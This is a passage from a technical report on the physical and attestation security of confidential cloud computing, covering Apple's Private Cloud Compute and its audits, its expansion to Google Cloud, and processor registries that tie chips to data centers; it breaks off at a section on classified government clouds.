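The toolkit lets people repeat its checks. It can run a single check on a single node, list the web addresses it queried and show the full responses. An auditor could pick 25 nodes from a batch, make the same queries by hand and compare the answers. This would reveal whether the toolkit had misread a record or skipped a check, but not whether the record itself was false, because both queries would return the same false answer. Apple acknowledges that its certificate authority is only as secure as the information that goes into it.

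The quorum makes it hard for one dishonest employee to certify a rogue node, since people from two other teams would have to miss the problem or cooperate. It offers less protection against Apple itself, because all three teams have the same employer.

Keeping the signing modules offline protects them from remote attackers, but not from someone with physical access. The toolkit therefore includes a check that the modules have issued no certificates outside the ceremonies. EY does not describe how this check works. Each module could, for example, count its signatures. If the count were 12,000 after one ceremony and 12,001 before the next, someone would have issued a certificate in between.

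### The user's device checks the certificate

Before sending a request, the user's device obtains an attestation from each node that might handle it. *The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* (2026) gives a formula for accepting a server workload B:

A(B) = VerifyAttestation(m(B)) ∧ m(B) ∈ L

Here m(B) is the measurement of the server's software and L is the public log of approved releases. The device encrypts its request for a node only if the node's attestation is valid and the measurement appears in the log. Otherwise, the node cannot read the request.

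The formula has no term for the factory images, the seal or the tamper switch. They affect the result only through the certificate, which is part of what the device verifies. The user therefore learns only one fact from all the physical evidence about a node, that Apple certified its key.

That fact can go out of date. If someone opens a node a year after the ceremony, the user depends on Apple to notice and withdraw the certificate. EY audits a process that includes "ongoing verification" of nodes, but its reports give no schedule for repeating the hardware checks.

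*Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026) provides some independent evidence about the device's side of the process. The researchers reverse-engineered the relevant software on a Mac and on an iPhone from Apple's program for security researchers. They identified the program that sends PCC requests and found that it also validates the nodes' attestations. Apple has published source code for some of this software, but outsiders cannot compile it and confirm that the result matches what Apple ships.

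A user's device may directly check only some of the nodes that handle its request. The contents list of Apple's PCC Security Guide, as captured by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to company documents, includes a chapter on "transitive trust", in which one node validates other nodes' attestations on the device's behalf. The device then relies on the first node to check the rest, so a compromised first node might pass data to a machine that the device would have refused.

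### What EY audited

Apple publishes EY's findings as SOC 3 reports, a standard format for an auditor's opinion on a company's internal controls. It issues one every quarter, covering the previous 12 months. The four published by July 2026 together cover July 31, 2024 to April 30, 2026. Each new report adds only three months of coverage, and all four include May to July 2025, so four favorable opinions are much weaker evidence than audits of four separate years would be.

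In the first report, signed in February 2026, and the fourth, signed that June, EY concluded that Apple's controls over provisioning were effective enough to give "reasonable assurance" that Apple had met its commitments on security, processing integrity and confidentiality. Neither report gives the number of ceremonies or nodes that EY tested, or the number of nodes that failed. Both reports cover periods that ended before Apple added Google's servers.

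The main exclusion concerns buildings. Apple runs PCC partly in its own data centers and partly in shared facilities, and it relies on three companies, Digital Realty, Equinix and NEXTDC, for physical security. EY did not examine whether those companies' security measures existed or worked. Apple instead assumes certain measures and reviews the companies' own audit reports once a year. It expects them to:

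- have an authorized person approve each person's access to the data center
- revoke access within 24 hours of deactivating an employee's or vendor's record
- review access every quarter
- control entrances to server areas electronically and record them on camera, keeping the images for 90 days unless the law or a contract sets a shorter limit.

Auditors often divide work this way, but here the excluded part includes the guards and locks that keep people away from running nodes. The measures are also fairly ordinary. If Apple found an altered node four months after the intrusion, the footage might already be gone, and the next annual review of the building's audit report would not recover it.

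EY also lists inherent limitations, which are risks that can defeat controls even when they work as designed. They include design flaws in components, failures at a supplier, and attacks on a particular company by "persistent attackers with the resources to use advanced technical means" and social engineering. The warning is general, and EY does not suggest that such an attack took place. But it means the favorable opinion shouldn't reassure anyone whose main worry is a foreign intelligence service.

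EY wrote the reports only for Apple, members of Apple's security research device program, and Apple's business customers. Other people may read them only if they accept that they have no formal right to rely on the auditor's opinion. This group includes most iPhone owners whose data passes through the nodes.

### Target diffusion

If an attacker gets an altered node through all these checks, target diffusion aims to stop them from sending a chosen person's requests to it. An attacker who also controlled the routing could do this in an ordinary cloud service. Target diffusion hides who sent each request until after the system has chosen the nodes.

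The device first proves to Apple's identity service that it is eligible to use PCC and receives a long-lived token. It later exchanges this token for a batch of one-time tokens and uses one for each request. Apple signs both kinds with blind signatures, which let the signer approve a token without seeing its final form. Apple can later verify its signature but cannot tell which user received the token.

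The request then goes through another company's relay, as in the WhatsApp exchange. Apple's load balancer sees which AI model the request needs, but not who sent it, and returns a list of nodes that are likely to be free. The device encrypts the request only for nodes on that list.

If an attacker has altered 10 nodes in a fleet of 10,000, and the load balancer chooses one node at random for each request, any given request has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching an altered node. To have a 50% chance of reading one particular request, the attacker would need to alter 5,000 nodes, and checks at the factory and data center could detect the tampering in any of them.

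A user's risk grows with each request. Someone who sends 10 requests a day sends 3,650 a year, and the chance that at least one reaches an altered node is 1 − 0.999^3,650, or about 97%. The attacker can't choose which request that will be, but can search everything the altered nodes receive for a name. PCC handles some email summaries, so many requests probably contain names. Target diffusion makes it very hard for an attacker to read a chosen message, but it only limits how much they learn about a frequent user.

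The real odds also depend on numbers missing from Apple's announcement. If each device encrypts its request for a list of 20 nodes, the list has about a 2% chance of including at least one of the 10 altered nodes. An attacker who also controlled the load balancer could then deliver the request to that node.

Apple says a compromised load balancer could be detected because its choices are "statistically auditable". With lists of 20 nodes from a fleet of 10,000, each node should appear on about 100 of every 50,000 lists. A node that appeared on 1,000 would stand out, but adding a node to one person's list once would only raise its count from about 100 to 101. The statistics can therefore reveal a broad attack, while protection against a narrow one depends on the load balancer not knowing whose request it is handling. That requires the relay company to keep users' internet addresses from Apple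 and from anyone who has broken into Apple's systems.

Dittmar and colleagues tested the tokens on the live service and found several differences from Apple's description. They could use a one-time token two to five times. Tokens from two different Macs worked together, although Apple says in its documentation that the service checks that they match. The nodes also did not verify the signature on the long-lived token, although Apple's published source includes code to do so.

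They also found that each one-time token contains a value derived from the long-lived token and a random number called a salt. A node receives all three, so an altered node could tell that several requests came from the same device, but not whose device it was. In the example above, an attacker who pooled the records of all 10 altered nodes might link the three or four requests a year that reached them. None of these flaws lets an attacker steer a chosen user to a chosen node. But they show that the running service did not fully match its documentation, even in a part that outsiders could test from an ordinary Mac.

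### Evidence for each claim

Cryptography enforces some of Apple's claims for every request, an auditor has examined others, and a few rest only on Apple's own statements.

| Claim | Main evidence | What a user still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Devices send data only to certified nodes running logged software | Cryptography | Apple certifies only sound nodes, and the device's software works as described |
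| A node's decryption keys cannot leave it | Cryptographic hardware | The Secure Enclave has no flaw that a physical attacker can exploit |
| The load balancer cannot identify users | Cryptography and an outside relay | Apple and the relay company do not combine their records |
| Three teams take part in every ceremony, and each certified node passes five checks | EY's audit | The records behind the checks match the hardware |
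| The signing modules issue no certificates outside ceremonies | EY's audit | The controls keep working after the audited period |
| The three outside companies keep intruders away from nodes | Those companies' own audits, which Apple reviews | Apple reads the audits carefully and the measures work |
| Apple images and seals each server and activates a tamper switch | Apple's statement | The steps happen as described and would catch a skilled intruder |
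| An outside observer monitors revalidation | Apple's statement | The observer is competent and free to object |

The last two rows are less certain than the others because EY's opinion covers provisioning as a whole. Its auditors may have looked at images or switch records, but they published no separate result for either. Apple's announcement does not name the observer. It could be EY, which would need to watch some ceremonies to audit them, but neither company says so. It is also unclear whether the observer can stop a ceremony or tell the public about a problem.

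Outside experts have had little information about the hardware. *PCC* (2024), a review by the security company Trail of Bits from the week of the announcement, relied solely on Apple's post. Since then, Apple has given researchers much better access to the software. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* announces a virtual version of a node that anyone can run on a suitable Mac, and a reward of up to $1 million for a remote attack that runs the attacker's code on a node with any privileges the attacker chooses.

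The virtual node contains a simulated Secure Enclave and runs almost the same software as a real node, so researchers can look for ways to make it leak data. They can't use it to test physical protections, because it has no chassis or tamper switch. Apple's list of rewards mentions vulnerabilities involving "physical or internal access", but the program as announced did not supply servers for researchers to test. Apple could let independent specialists try to open and alter a sealed node, then publish how many of their changes the revalidation team found.

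## Apple's move to Google Cloud and other providers' published claims

Apple photographs and seals the PCC servers it builds, and activates a tamper switch in each one. On June 8, 2026, it announced that PCC would also run on servers in Google's data centers. The announcement makes no claim about photographing those servers or about tamper switches in them.

The Google servers handle the most demanding requests, such as complex reasoning and jobs in which a model operates other software for the user. They run models that Apple built with technology from Google's Gemini family. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026), Google's account of the hardware, describes a combination of Intel processors with TDX, Nvidia Blackwell GPUs with their own confidential-computing features, and Google's Titan, a security chip that checks a machine's firmware at startup and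 gives the machine a cryptographic identity.

Apple says PCC's core requirements have not changed. The servers must still discard a user's data after each request, shut administrators out of running nodes and prevent attackers from targeting a specific user. Apple called the summer of 2026 a preview period in which the service would gradually gain the full set of protections, but did not say which ones were missing at launch.

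### Memory slots and the host's software

The move brings back a risk that Apple's own hardware largely avoids, which is that an attacker could fit an interposer between a memory module and its slot. Intel servers normally use removable memory modules, and both TEE.fail and DDRop work against TDX. Apple does not name the Intel processor it uses.

Apple's main safeguards are in software. Apple does not rely on the processor alone to keep the host's software away from users' data, partly because highly privileged host software can sometimes infer secrets from side channels such as timing. It requires all software from the firmware to the host's operating system to be trustworthy, and promises to publish all of it for inspection. Apple and Google wrote an open-source version of the host software for this purpose.

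This should also make some physical attacks harder. TEE.fail, for example, also requires control of the host's operating system. A rogue technician who loaded an altered operating system on a PCC server would change its measurements, so the technician would need to exploit a flaw in the approved software instead. Apple also keeps the attested keys in a separate confidential virtual machine that receives no outside input, and frequently restarts the shared AI software. These steps reduce an attacker's chances of finding and using such a flaw, but none would reveal the interposer.

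### The hardware ledger

To counter supply-chain attacks, Apple maintains an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware in the PCC fleet. Like the ledger behind Microsoft's Project Odyssey, it should expose any change to an old entry.

If an intruder replaces a server's motherboard with one that contains a malicious chip, the new board's Titan chip will have an identity that does not match the ledger, so Apple can refuse to use the server. The same check should catch a complete server brought in from elsewhere. An accomplice could add the new identity to the ledger, but the false entry would remain for investigators to find. Microsoft's ledger covers its own machines, whereas Apple, as the customer, keeps its own record of Google's, so a Google employee who altered Google's inventory would not automatically alter Apple's.

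Like a component list, the ledger does not reveal a passive interposer, and it does not protect against parts altered before Apple recorded them. Its value also depends on how Apple gets the information. InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026) says Apple tracks every physical component independently of Google, but Apple's announcement makes a weaker claim. If Google's staff scan each new server and send Apple the results, Apple still depends on their honesty.

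Apple has not said whether the ledger lists individual parts or only whole machines, whether users' devices check it, or whether outsiders can read it. Google's separate registry of its hosts is public.

### Attestation through two vendors

Apple's second rule covers any component that an attacker could use to extract users' data. Attestation of its software must rest on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. Apple does not list the components or the vendor pairs, but Intel's processor and Google's Titan chip would be one plausible pair.

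Suppose an attacker uses TEE.fail to steal an Intel certification key, then forges a TDX report on a home computer. The report describes approved PCC software but contains the attacker's public key. A phone that checked only Intel's signature would accept the report and encrypt the user's request for the attacker. If the phone also required evidence from Titan, the forgery would fail, because an Intel key cannot produce Titan's signature. This requirement also protects the user if a government forces Intel to hand over its keys or somebody finds a flaw that exposes the keys in a whole generation of Intel chips.

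Both signatures have to come from the same machine. A forger might try to borrow a Titan signature from an uncompromised Google server, much as the TEE.fail attack borrowed a GPU's attestation. Apple must have some way to link the two signatures, but its announcement does not describe it.

How much the second root adds depends on how independent the two risks are. If an attacker had a 1% chance of defeating each root, and defeating one did not help with the other, the chance of defeating both would be 1 in 10,000. The chance would be higher for a rogue technician, because someone alone with an open server could attack both chips in one visit. A government could also put pressure on several vendors at once, and Intel, Google and Nvidia are all American companies. Jonathan Sandhu, a systems architect quoted by InfoQ, asked what would happen if Google had to comply with a government request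 that Apple would have fought in court.

Some attacks do not require a forged attestation. One version of DDRop reads a protected virtual machine's memory and leaves its attestation unchanged. On a server attacked this way, both vendors' evidence would be valid while the data leaked.

*Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) announced that customers of Confidential Space, a Google service for analyzing data from several organizations together, can have Intel, instead of Google, check the attestation evidence. A dishonest Google employee then can't approve bad evidence. But this makes customers more dependent on Intel, and a report signed with a stolen Intel key could pass Intel's check too. Apple's rule is stronger because it requires a second vendor to supply its own evidence.

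### What Apple has added since June

Apple promised more technical detail in a talk that month and in an update to its PCC Security Guide later in the year. Ivan Krstić, who leads Apple's security engineering, gave the talk on June 24 at the Confidential Computing Summit (2026). As Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026) reports, Krstić ranked cloud AI systems on four levels:

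- Level 0 systems protect data mainly through company policies.
- Level 1 systems add isolated environments that others can audit, with measured startup and tamper-resistant logs.
- Level 2 systems let outsiders verify the software and prevent the operator from targeting particular users.
- Level 3 systems also defend against sophisticated side-channel attacks and tampering in the hardware supply chain, and require less trust in the cloud provider.

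Krstić argued that most systems now in use reach Level 1 at best, according to the Confidential Computing Consortium's *Confidential Computing Summit 2026* (2026). The talk also described sharing control among several vendors, so that users need not fully trust even the hardware supplier. Both accounts of the talk cover this design, and Converge Digest also mentions the hardware inventory, but neither mentions photographs of boards or sensors in the chassis. Apple wrote the scale itself, and a system could apparently meet the supply-chain part of Level 3 with cryptographic records alone.

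It is unclear whether the update to the guide has appeared. InfoQ described it in July as forthcoming, and in August the June announcement was still the newest post on Apple's security research blog (2026). An undated contents list captured by ConductAtlas includes a chapter on hardware integrity but none named after Google Cloud. The list may predate the update, or the existing chapters may cover Google's hardware as well as Apple's.

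Apple has also promised researchers access to live PCC nodes in a research mode. This would let them test the software on real Google hardware, which they cannot do with a virtual node. Apple does not offer in the announcement to let them open a server.

### Google's Titanium design

The physical protection of these servers therefore depends heavily on Google's own design. Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* (2024) describes the security chips, custom motherboards and encryption Google uses across its infrastructure. The central idea is that the trusted area ends at the edge of each chip's package. Google assumes that someone may have tampered with anything outside the package, including circuit boards, the wiring on them, connectors and cables.

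The Titan chip sits between the flash chip that stores a server's firmware and the components that boot from it, including the main processor and management controller. If an intruder replaces the flash chip, Google's central systems should block the machine, because no server may enter production until its reported hardware and software match what Google expects.

An intruder might instead attach a device to the wires between Titan and the flash chip and feed Titan false data, which is easier because the wires are fairly slow. To counter this, Google puts another root of trust, Caliptra, inside the processors and accelerators. A device on the board can still send the wrong firmware, but it cannot get between Caliptra and the chip Caliptra protects.

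Google also encrypts data before it crosses a network cable, so someone who taps the cable gets only ciphertext. Its motherboards leave out many of the connectors an intruder could use and support signals that appear to show when someone plugs in or removes a connector. Google restricts what devices in the high-speed slots for GPUs and other cards can read. In 2024 it was still adding encryption to those connections to stop more sophisticated interposers.

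Google also tries not to depend on building security. Its data centers have metal detectors that can catch someone leaving with a drive, but it encrypts the drives anyway and does not permanently store the keys on the machines that contain the drives. At smaller sites with weaker security, it encrypts memory even on servers that do not offer confidential computing.

Distrusting the board is the right principle, but the processors Google buys do not fully implement it, and the memory bus is the main exception. Google lists as a threat a thief who freezes a memory module to preserve its contents and carries it out of the building, and memory encryption is a good defense against that. Google Cloud also claims that confidential computing helps protect memory from physical manipulation, but the document dates from September 2024, before the attacks that undermined this claim. Google can choose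 how to encrypt its own drives and network links, but Intel and AMD decide how their processors encrypt memory, and their method does not stop interposers.

The document also treats the physical attacker mainly as a rogue employee or contractor. The design offers much less to someone who needs to check on Google, because Google decides which machines to block.

### The confidential TPU

In November 2026, Google extended confidential computing to its own AI chips, TPUs. According to TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips*, the new TPU 8tx system pairs TPUs with AMD's fifth-generation EPYC processors. AMD's technology checks each TPU's identity and security settings before giving it direct access to protected memory. This should stop an intruder from substituting a different accelerator, provided the TPU's identity key is safe.

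AMD says prompts, model weights and intermediate results stay encrypted in the host's memory and on their way to the TPU. AMD promises "hardware isolation" while the TPU is running, which leaves open whether the TPU's own memory is encrypted. TechRadar notes that Google had not yet published key security details.

Selected customers will be able to install the system in their own data centers. Mark Lohmeyer, who runs AI infrastructure at Google Cloud, argued that the technology lowers the risk of physical operators reaching sensitive data, even in other companies' buildings. The technology probably stops an operator who has only ordinary administrative tools, but the TEE.fail attack worked against this generation of AMD processors. A company that sends its model weights to someone else's building needs physical protection most, but it cannot count on Google's guards, metal detectors or rack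 alarms there.

### Comparing the providers

The table compares the companies' published claims about physical security. For Google, "not published" means the claim does not appear in its Titanium document, its paper on the space around the rack or its accounts of PCC. "Not established" means it is unclear whether the company has published the claim, and is not evidence that the company lacks the practice.

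| Claim | Google | Microsoft | Amazon | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board inspection | Not published | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Chassis sensing | Chassis and rack-door signals; alarmed enclosures on some racks | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Custody | Hardware identity checked before production; shipping and handover records not published | Identities of root-of-trust chips tracked from the factory; share of fleet unclear | Not established | Not established |
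| Site security | Metal detectors and other access controls; some servers in other companies' buildings | Not established | Not established | Insiders named as a threat; site measures not established |
| Outside audit | Reviews of two confidential services by NCC Group; physical audit not published | Not established | Not established for confidential servers | Approved software logged by Cloudflare; physical audit not established |

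The outside reviews of Google's services show why the last row should be read with care. In the spring of 2025, the security company NCC Group (2025) assessed Confidential Space, including its use of Intel TDX and of Intel's service for checking attestations. Later that year, it reviewed Private AI Compute, Google's counterpart to PCC. The second review included checking whether a crash could expose private data and whether rules on outgoing traffic worked. The reviewers noted that they could only partly cover some components, including the attestation between the service's front end and its AI models. Such reviews can find serious flaws in software, but they would not find an extra part on a motherboard.

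Apple's arrangement adds one thing to what Google offers, which is a ledger that Apple itself keeps of the machines that serve PCC. Google's other customers do not get this ledger.

Microsoft and Amazon also spoke at the June summit, focusing on limiting and verifying software. According to the Confidential Computing Consortium, Mark Russinovich of Microsoft described a planned "virtual data diode", a one-way gate that would give customers cryptographic control over any data leaving their systems. It is meant to stop even a provider acting under compulsion from taking the data. But data collected by a passive interposer would never pass through the gate. Matt Wilson of Amazon asked customers to "please verify my work" and called for rigorous proof that software is sound. Customers can examine such a proof from anywhere, but they need access to the server, or evidence from someone who has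 it, to verify the condition of a particular board.

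## Registries that tie a processor to a known data center

A customer who cannot inspect a server can at least try to find out whose data center it is in, but a standard attestation report does not help. For example, Google publishes the firmware for its confidential virtual machines, so a report from a TDX server in a basement could look just like one from Google Cloud, as *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* points out. Google has since published a registry of its confidential hosts, and chipmakers, researchers and blockchain companies have developed other remedies. In each, a named organization vouches for particular machines.

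### How a relay attack works

Suppose a hospital will send patient records only to servers in a certain company's guarded data center. An attacker owns a TDX server with an interposer in one of its memory slots and rents a machine in the guarded data center. When the hospital asks for evidence, the attacker sends a genuine attestation report for the approved software from their own server and genuine location evidence from the rented machine. If the hospital checks the two separately, both pass, and the hospital sends the records to the server with the interposer.

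This is a relay attack, also known as a proxy attack. TEE.fail used the same technique with a GPU's attestation. *TEE Anchor* describes a version in which the attacker doesn't need to rent a machine, because the evidence of location is a certificate that the company publishes for anyone to download.

To stop the attack, the hospital has to confirm that both pieces of evidence refer to the same machine. It can do this by matching a chip ID, if the ID appears in both. On Intel's servers, the Platform Provisioning ID (PPID) is in the certificate that Intel issues for the machine's key. AMD puts an equivalent number in the attestation report itself.

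Chip IDs are still useful if the attacker has stolen a key from the basement server. Intel's certificate ties that key to the chip it came from, so any report forged with it traces back to the basement server's PPID, which is not on the company's list.

### Certificates from the chipmaker or the owner

AMD's remedy is the Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK), a signing key that it can supply in place of the chip's own. AMD derives the VLEK from a seed that it keeps for each cloud provider. The provider requests a VLEK for one machine, identified by its chip ID and firmware versions, and installs it. The machine then signs its reports with the VLEK, and the customer checks that AMD's certificate for the key belongs to the expected provider.

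AMD can sign the certificate without anyone from AMD visiting the machine. *TEE Anchor* notes that VLEK works only with SEV-SNP and seems to be open only to cloud providers, so a bank with its own servers probably couldn't use it. Some large providers may not use it either. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* describes chip-specific certificates for Google's SEV-SNP machines.

Intel's remedy, Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE), has the cloud provider endorse the machines it owns. As Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach explain, the provider first records the permanent ID of every processor it buys. When a new server first starts, it generates its own identifier, the Platform Instance Identity (PIID). An Intel-signed manifest links the PIID to the processors inside, so the provider can confirm that it bought them. The provider then signs an endorsement stating that the PIID belongs to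 one of its machines, and the customer compares that PIID with the one in the machine's attestation evidence.

*A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), a draft from Intel, sets out the format, which covers only SGX and TDX. An owner may let another company sign on its behalf, so the draft recommends showing the customer both names. The customer has to decide which signers to trust, because the draft doesn't list approved ones.

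POE has been slow to arrive. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* criticized Intel earlier in 2026 for not having released the tools, which hosting companies were waiting for. By July, Bronk and colleagues could list open-source programs for creating and checking endorsements.

*TEE Anchor*, from the Japanese company Acompany, uses the same kind of certificates that secure websites. An administrator verifies the chipmaker's signature on a machine's evidence and extracts the chip ID. The administrator's organization then puts the chip ID in a certificate and signs it with its own key. A customer runs the normal attestation checks, verifies the organization's certificate, and compares the chip ID in the certificate with the one in the machine's evidence. The designers chose the chip ID instead of the attestation key because attestation keys change with every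 security update, so the organization would have to issue new certificates each time.

Acompany's prototype supports SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP and Arm's CCA, although the team emulated the Arm hardware because no production machines were available. Any organization, including a dishonest one, can issue these certificates, so a valid certificate is useful only if the customer already has reason to trust its issuer.

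### Google's public list of hosts

Google's registry requires no new certificate. Google's *TDX CVM attestation and provenance* explains how to check a report from a TDX virtual machine. A program extracts the processor's identifier (PPID) from Intel's certificate and looks for a file under that identifier in a public Google storage folder. If the file exists, Google has registered the processor as one of its hosts. The example file contains only a location, "us-central1", and the date Google last provisioned the machine's attestation certificates.

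Google also places a hash of the customer's project number, zone and virtual machine number in the attestation report. This lets customers confirm that a report belongs to their own virtual machine rather than someone else's on Google Cloud. Google's program gets these values from a service inside Google Cloud, so an outside user would need to get them from whoever runs the virtual machine.

Flashbots, which runs TDX services for blockchain traders, has added the registry check to its attestation software. It prefers POE, which any hosting company could adopt, but chose Google's registry because it was already available. Flashbots says users can now tell whether a report comes from a Google data center "or potentially someone's basement", though the check shows only whether Google has registered the chip.

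### Adding evidence from a TPM

The research paper *Proof of Cloud* proposes Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA), which combines the processor's report with evidence from the server's TPM, a separate security chip. The cloud provider certifies the TPM. The stricter version is for customers who rent a whole physical server, and works as follows:

1. As the server starts, an Intel feature called TXT measures the host's software and records the results in the TPM. That software includes a virtual TPM, a program that does a TPM's job for virtual machines.
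2. The virtual TPM creates a signing key that works only while the recorded measurements match an approved set. The physical TPM signs a hash of the public key.
3. The confidential virtual machine puts a hash of the same public key in its TDX report.
4. The customer sends a nonce, receives the TDX report and a signed statement from the virtual TPM, and checks that the keys and measurements match and that the provider has certified the physical TPM.

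The measurements alone could not identify the server, because two servers running the same software produce the same values. The provider's certificate identifies the TPM, and the shared key links the TPM to the virtual machine. If an attacker ran the virtual machine at home and used a statement from a rented server, the key in the home machine's report should not match.

The paper formally proves that DCEA stops relay attacks, assuming the attacker controls the host's software but cannot forge hardware signatures. But an attacker with an Intel key stolen from a home server could put the rented server's key into a forged TDX report. To catch this, the customer would also need a list showing which processor belongs with which TPM.

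Unlike VLEK, POE and *TEE Anchor*, DCEA offers evidence about the host's software. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach argue that this evidence matters because a malicious insider could run an altered hypervisor on a genuine, endorsed server and use side channels to learn a customer's secrets.

It also demands more from the provider. The team built its prototype on Intel TDX. Of the five cloud companies it compared, only Google fully supported both the stricter version and a weaker one for ordinary rented virtual machines. In the weaker version, the provider runs the virtual TPM. AMD's SEV-SNP lacks the registers that record software loaded after startup. Arm's design has them, but the team knew of no hardware it could buy.

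DCEA takes longer than checking a certificate. In 500 runs, a physical TPM took about 550 milliseconds on average to produce a signed statement, and a virtual TPM took about 300. The whole DCEA process took roughly 600 milliseconds on Google Cloud. On TDX, *TEE Anchor* added about 5 milliseconds to the normal attestation checks, and each of its certificate operations took less than 10 milliseconds.

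These figures measure different work. The TPM signs a new statement for each request, whereas *TEE Anchor* checks a certificate that the organization signed earlier, and its timings exclude creating and delivering the attestation report. Even 600 milliseconds is a minor delay for a customer who attests a server once and uses it for an hour. The delay would matter more if a phone had to check a different server for every request.

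### The Proof of Cloud Alliance

The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of blockchain and privacy companies, maintains a joint registry of chip IDs and data centers. Unlike the other schemes, it sends people to look at the machines. *TEE Anchor* lists other ways to register a machine, including DCEA and tamper-evident radio tags.

To check a server, a customer sends the server's attestation evidence to the Alliance's software. According to its documentation, *trust server*, the software extracts the PPID or AMD chip ID, compares it with lists of approved and revoked machines, and returns a signed token if the machine passes. It supports SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP.

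Accounts differ on how many members must approve an entry. zkVerify (2025), a member, wrote that several members check and sign each one. *TEE Anchor* describes a majority vote. An article on the website of the blockchain company iExec, also titled *Proof of Cloud*, states that all members in a group must agree. In a group of nine, five dishonest members could add a false entry by majority vote, but a single honest member could block it if all nine had to agree.

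The iExec article also claims that the members' approval shows a machine to be "safe and untampered". A witness can confirm that a particular processor was in a particular building on the day of the visit, but could not rule out an interposer without opening the case. The visit also would not show whether anyone moved or tampered with the machine afterward.

*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* criticizes the Alliance's vetting on practical grounds. The Alliance has planned three levels of assurance: human witnesses, evidence based on DCEA, and continuous monitoring. When the essay appeared, only the first was in operation. The Alliance had also promised a public log of its entries, but outsiders could not search it, so they had to trust the answer they got about each machine.

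Its other objection is that witnesses cannot visit enough machines. A team that checked 20 servers a day would need 500 working days, or about two years, to check 10,000. The author's employer uses the services of Phala, one of the companies behind the Alliance, so the criticism comes from a fairly sympathetic source. The Alliance does not appear to have replied publicly.

The table compares the six schemes.

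| Scheme | What the customer checks | Who vouches for the machine | Processors | Outside visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLEK | Provider linked to the signing key | AMD, at the provider's request | AMD SEV-SNP | Not required |
| POE | PIID | Owner or its delegate | Intel SGX and TDX | Not required |
| TEE Anchor | Chip ID | Any organization | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, Arm CCA (emulated) | Not required |
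| Google's registry | PPID | Google | Intel TDX | None described |
| DCEA | TPM certificate, shared key and software measurements | Provider | Intel TDX | Not required |
| Proof of Cloud Alliance | PPID or AMD chip ID | Alliance members | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Yes, by human witnesses |

### If someone moves a registered machine

A registered chip may no longer be in the data center, because its ID does not change when someone moves it. A stolen server would likewise keep its PIID unless someone performed a factory reset. The location in Google's file is only what Google entered. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach describe such registries as a snapshot of the provider's records.

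DCEA might not reveal the move, because a server's TPM travels with its motherboard. Network delays might show that a server had moved to another continent, but *Proof of Cloud* describes them as too noisy for precise location. An unusually old date in Google's file could be a clue, although Google's guide gives no maximum age.

The provider is most likely to notice a theft first, because the server disappears from its network and inventory. It then has to tell customers. With *TEE Anchor*, the organization can revoke the machine's certificate immediately, without waiting for Intel or AMD. Checking the revocation list is optional, but customers who skip it would still accept the stolen server. The check adds less than a millisecond, so there is little reason to skip it.

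POE has no such list for individual endorsements. A factory reset makes the old endorsement useless, but a thief might not perform one. The owner can revoke the certificate that signed the endorsement, but this also cancels every other endorsement signed with that certificate. Bronk and colleagues suggest using separate certificates for different batches of machines to limit the disruption.

Otherwise the owner has to wait for the endorsement to expire. Intel's software sets a default lifetime of five years, so a server stolen after one year could still pass verification for another four. The draft recommends shorter periods. If a provider renewed its endorsements every 30 days, and only for machines it could still find, a stolen server would pass verification for at most 30 days.

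Signing more often would take little computing time. If each endorsement took 7 milliseconds, about as long as *TEE Anchor* takes to issue a certificate, one computer could renew 100,000 in under 12 minutes. The difficult part is confirming that all 100,000 servers are still in place. Without that check, automatic renewal would also renew a stolen server's endorsement.

### Attacks on machines that stay in place

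An attacker may not need to move the server. A rogue technician could use TEE.fail to steal a registered Intel machine's key and then forge reports elsewhere. Those reports would trace back to the registered machine's PPID, so they would pass Google's check and *TEE Anchor*'s. DCEA would make this harder, because an Intel key cannot produce the TPM's signature, but an attacker who could still run software on the server might obtain that signature.

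*TEE Anchor* expressly excludes attackers who can reach the organization's own machines, whether through poor management or tampering in the supply chain. *Proof of Cloud* also assumes that the provider won't tamper with its hardware, because the damage to its reputation would outweigh any gain. This assumption is reasonable for a commercial cloud company in ordinary circumstances, but not for one under inspection.

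A reader of *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* asked whether its advice amounted to trusting Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The author replied that physical custody is what a provider's endorsement covers, but conceded that a government with power over the provider remains a threat.

Even so, the schemes greatly reduce the number of people who could carry out an attack. Anyone with a suitable server and some cheap equipment could otherwise imitate a guarded data center. The schemes force an attacker to reach a registered machine, corrupt the organization that vouches for it, or find a flaw in the software or the processor. The customer also learns which organization to hold responsible. Apple's ledger of Google hardware has a similar purpose.

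A registry entry could also depend on physical checks, such as chassis alarms. *Proof of Cloud* suggests that, for servers outside the cloud, a trusted authority could certify machines based on tamper-evident enclosures and intrusion-sensor records as well as attestation.

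## Classified government cloud regions

A processor registry relies on a company or an alliance to vouch for where a machine is, but in a classified cloud region a government agency also vouches for the building. Amazon and Microsoft run groups of data centers, called regions, for US Secret and Top Secret data, and Google supplies a disconnected version of its cloud for the same work. Information is Secret if its release could cause serious damage to US national security, and Top Secret if the damage could be exceptionally grave. The physical security of these clouds is the strictest that commercial cloud companies are publicly known to operate.

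The government publishes its rules for these buildings in some detail, but much less about how anyone inspects the servers inside.

### Buildings, staff and AI hardware

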